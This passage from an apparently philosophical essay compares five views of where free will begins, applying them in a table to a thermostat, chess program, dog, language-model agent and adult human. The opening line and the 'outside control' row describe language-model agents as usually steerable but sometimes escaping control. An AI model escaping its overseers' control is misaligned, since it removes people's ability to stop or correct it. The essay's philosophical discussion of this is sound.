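- Can the people in charge notice what it is doing and stop it in time? If not, they shouldn't let it loose.

Only the last of these depends on particular observers, and it should, because a small company may be unable to contain an agent that a large laboratory can. Being unable to contain an agent is a reason for caution about it, but not evidence that it has free will. If we use several thresholds, "Is it free?" may not have a yes-or-no answer.

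The table below applies the five views to some familiar systems. For the first view, the observer is an ordinary user or owner. The last row gives the compatibilist version of the fifth view.

| Free will begins where... | Thermostat | Chess program | Dog | Language-model agent | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| understanding runs out | No: easy to understand | Yes for a baffled user, less so for its programmer | Yes for most owners, less so for a trainer | Yes for users, partly for developers | Yes: nobody understands people fully |
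| no possible observer could predict | No: simple rule | No: a copy predicts it | Unknown: depends on how brains work | No: a rerun can repeat it in principle | Unknown: same reason as the dog |
| outside control ends | No: the owner sets it | Hardly: easy to stop, hard to steer | Partly: trainable but disobedient | Partly: usually steerable, sometimes escapes | Mostly: others can rarely dictate choices |
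| choice is the best explanation | No: a switch explains it | No: a rule for moves explains it | Probably: wants and options explain a lot | Open: rival explanations need comparing | Yes: choice is often indispensable |
| the agent's own capacities suffice | No: cannot recognise reasons | No: cannot question its aim | Slightly: learns but cannot assess reasons | Open: responds to some reasons, perhaps unreliably | Usually: recognises reasons and acts on them |

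Source incompatibilists would answer "no" throughout the last row if determinism is true. List doesn't discuss dogs, but he thinks that great apes plausibly meet his conditions and that animals largely lack the further capacity for moral thought.

The first two views both rest on an observer's failure, yet they disagree about the language-model agent, because its users can't understand it but its developers can copy it. Researchers could make progress on the two open verdicts by rerunning an agent with different reasons presented to it. They can't settle the dog's "unknown" this way, because they can't save a dog's state and rerun it from there.
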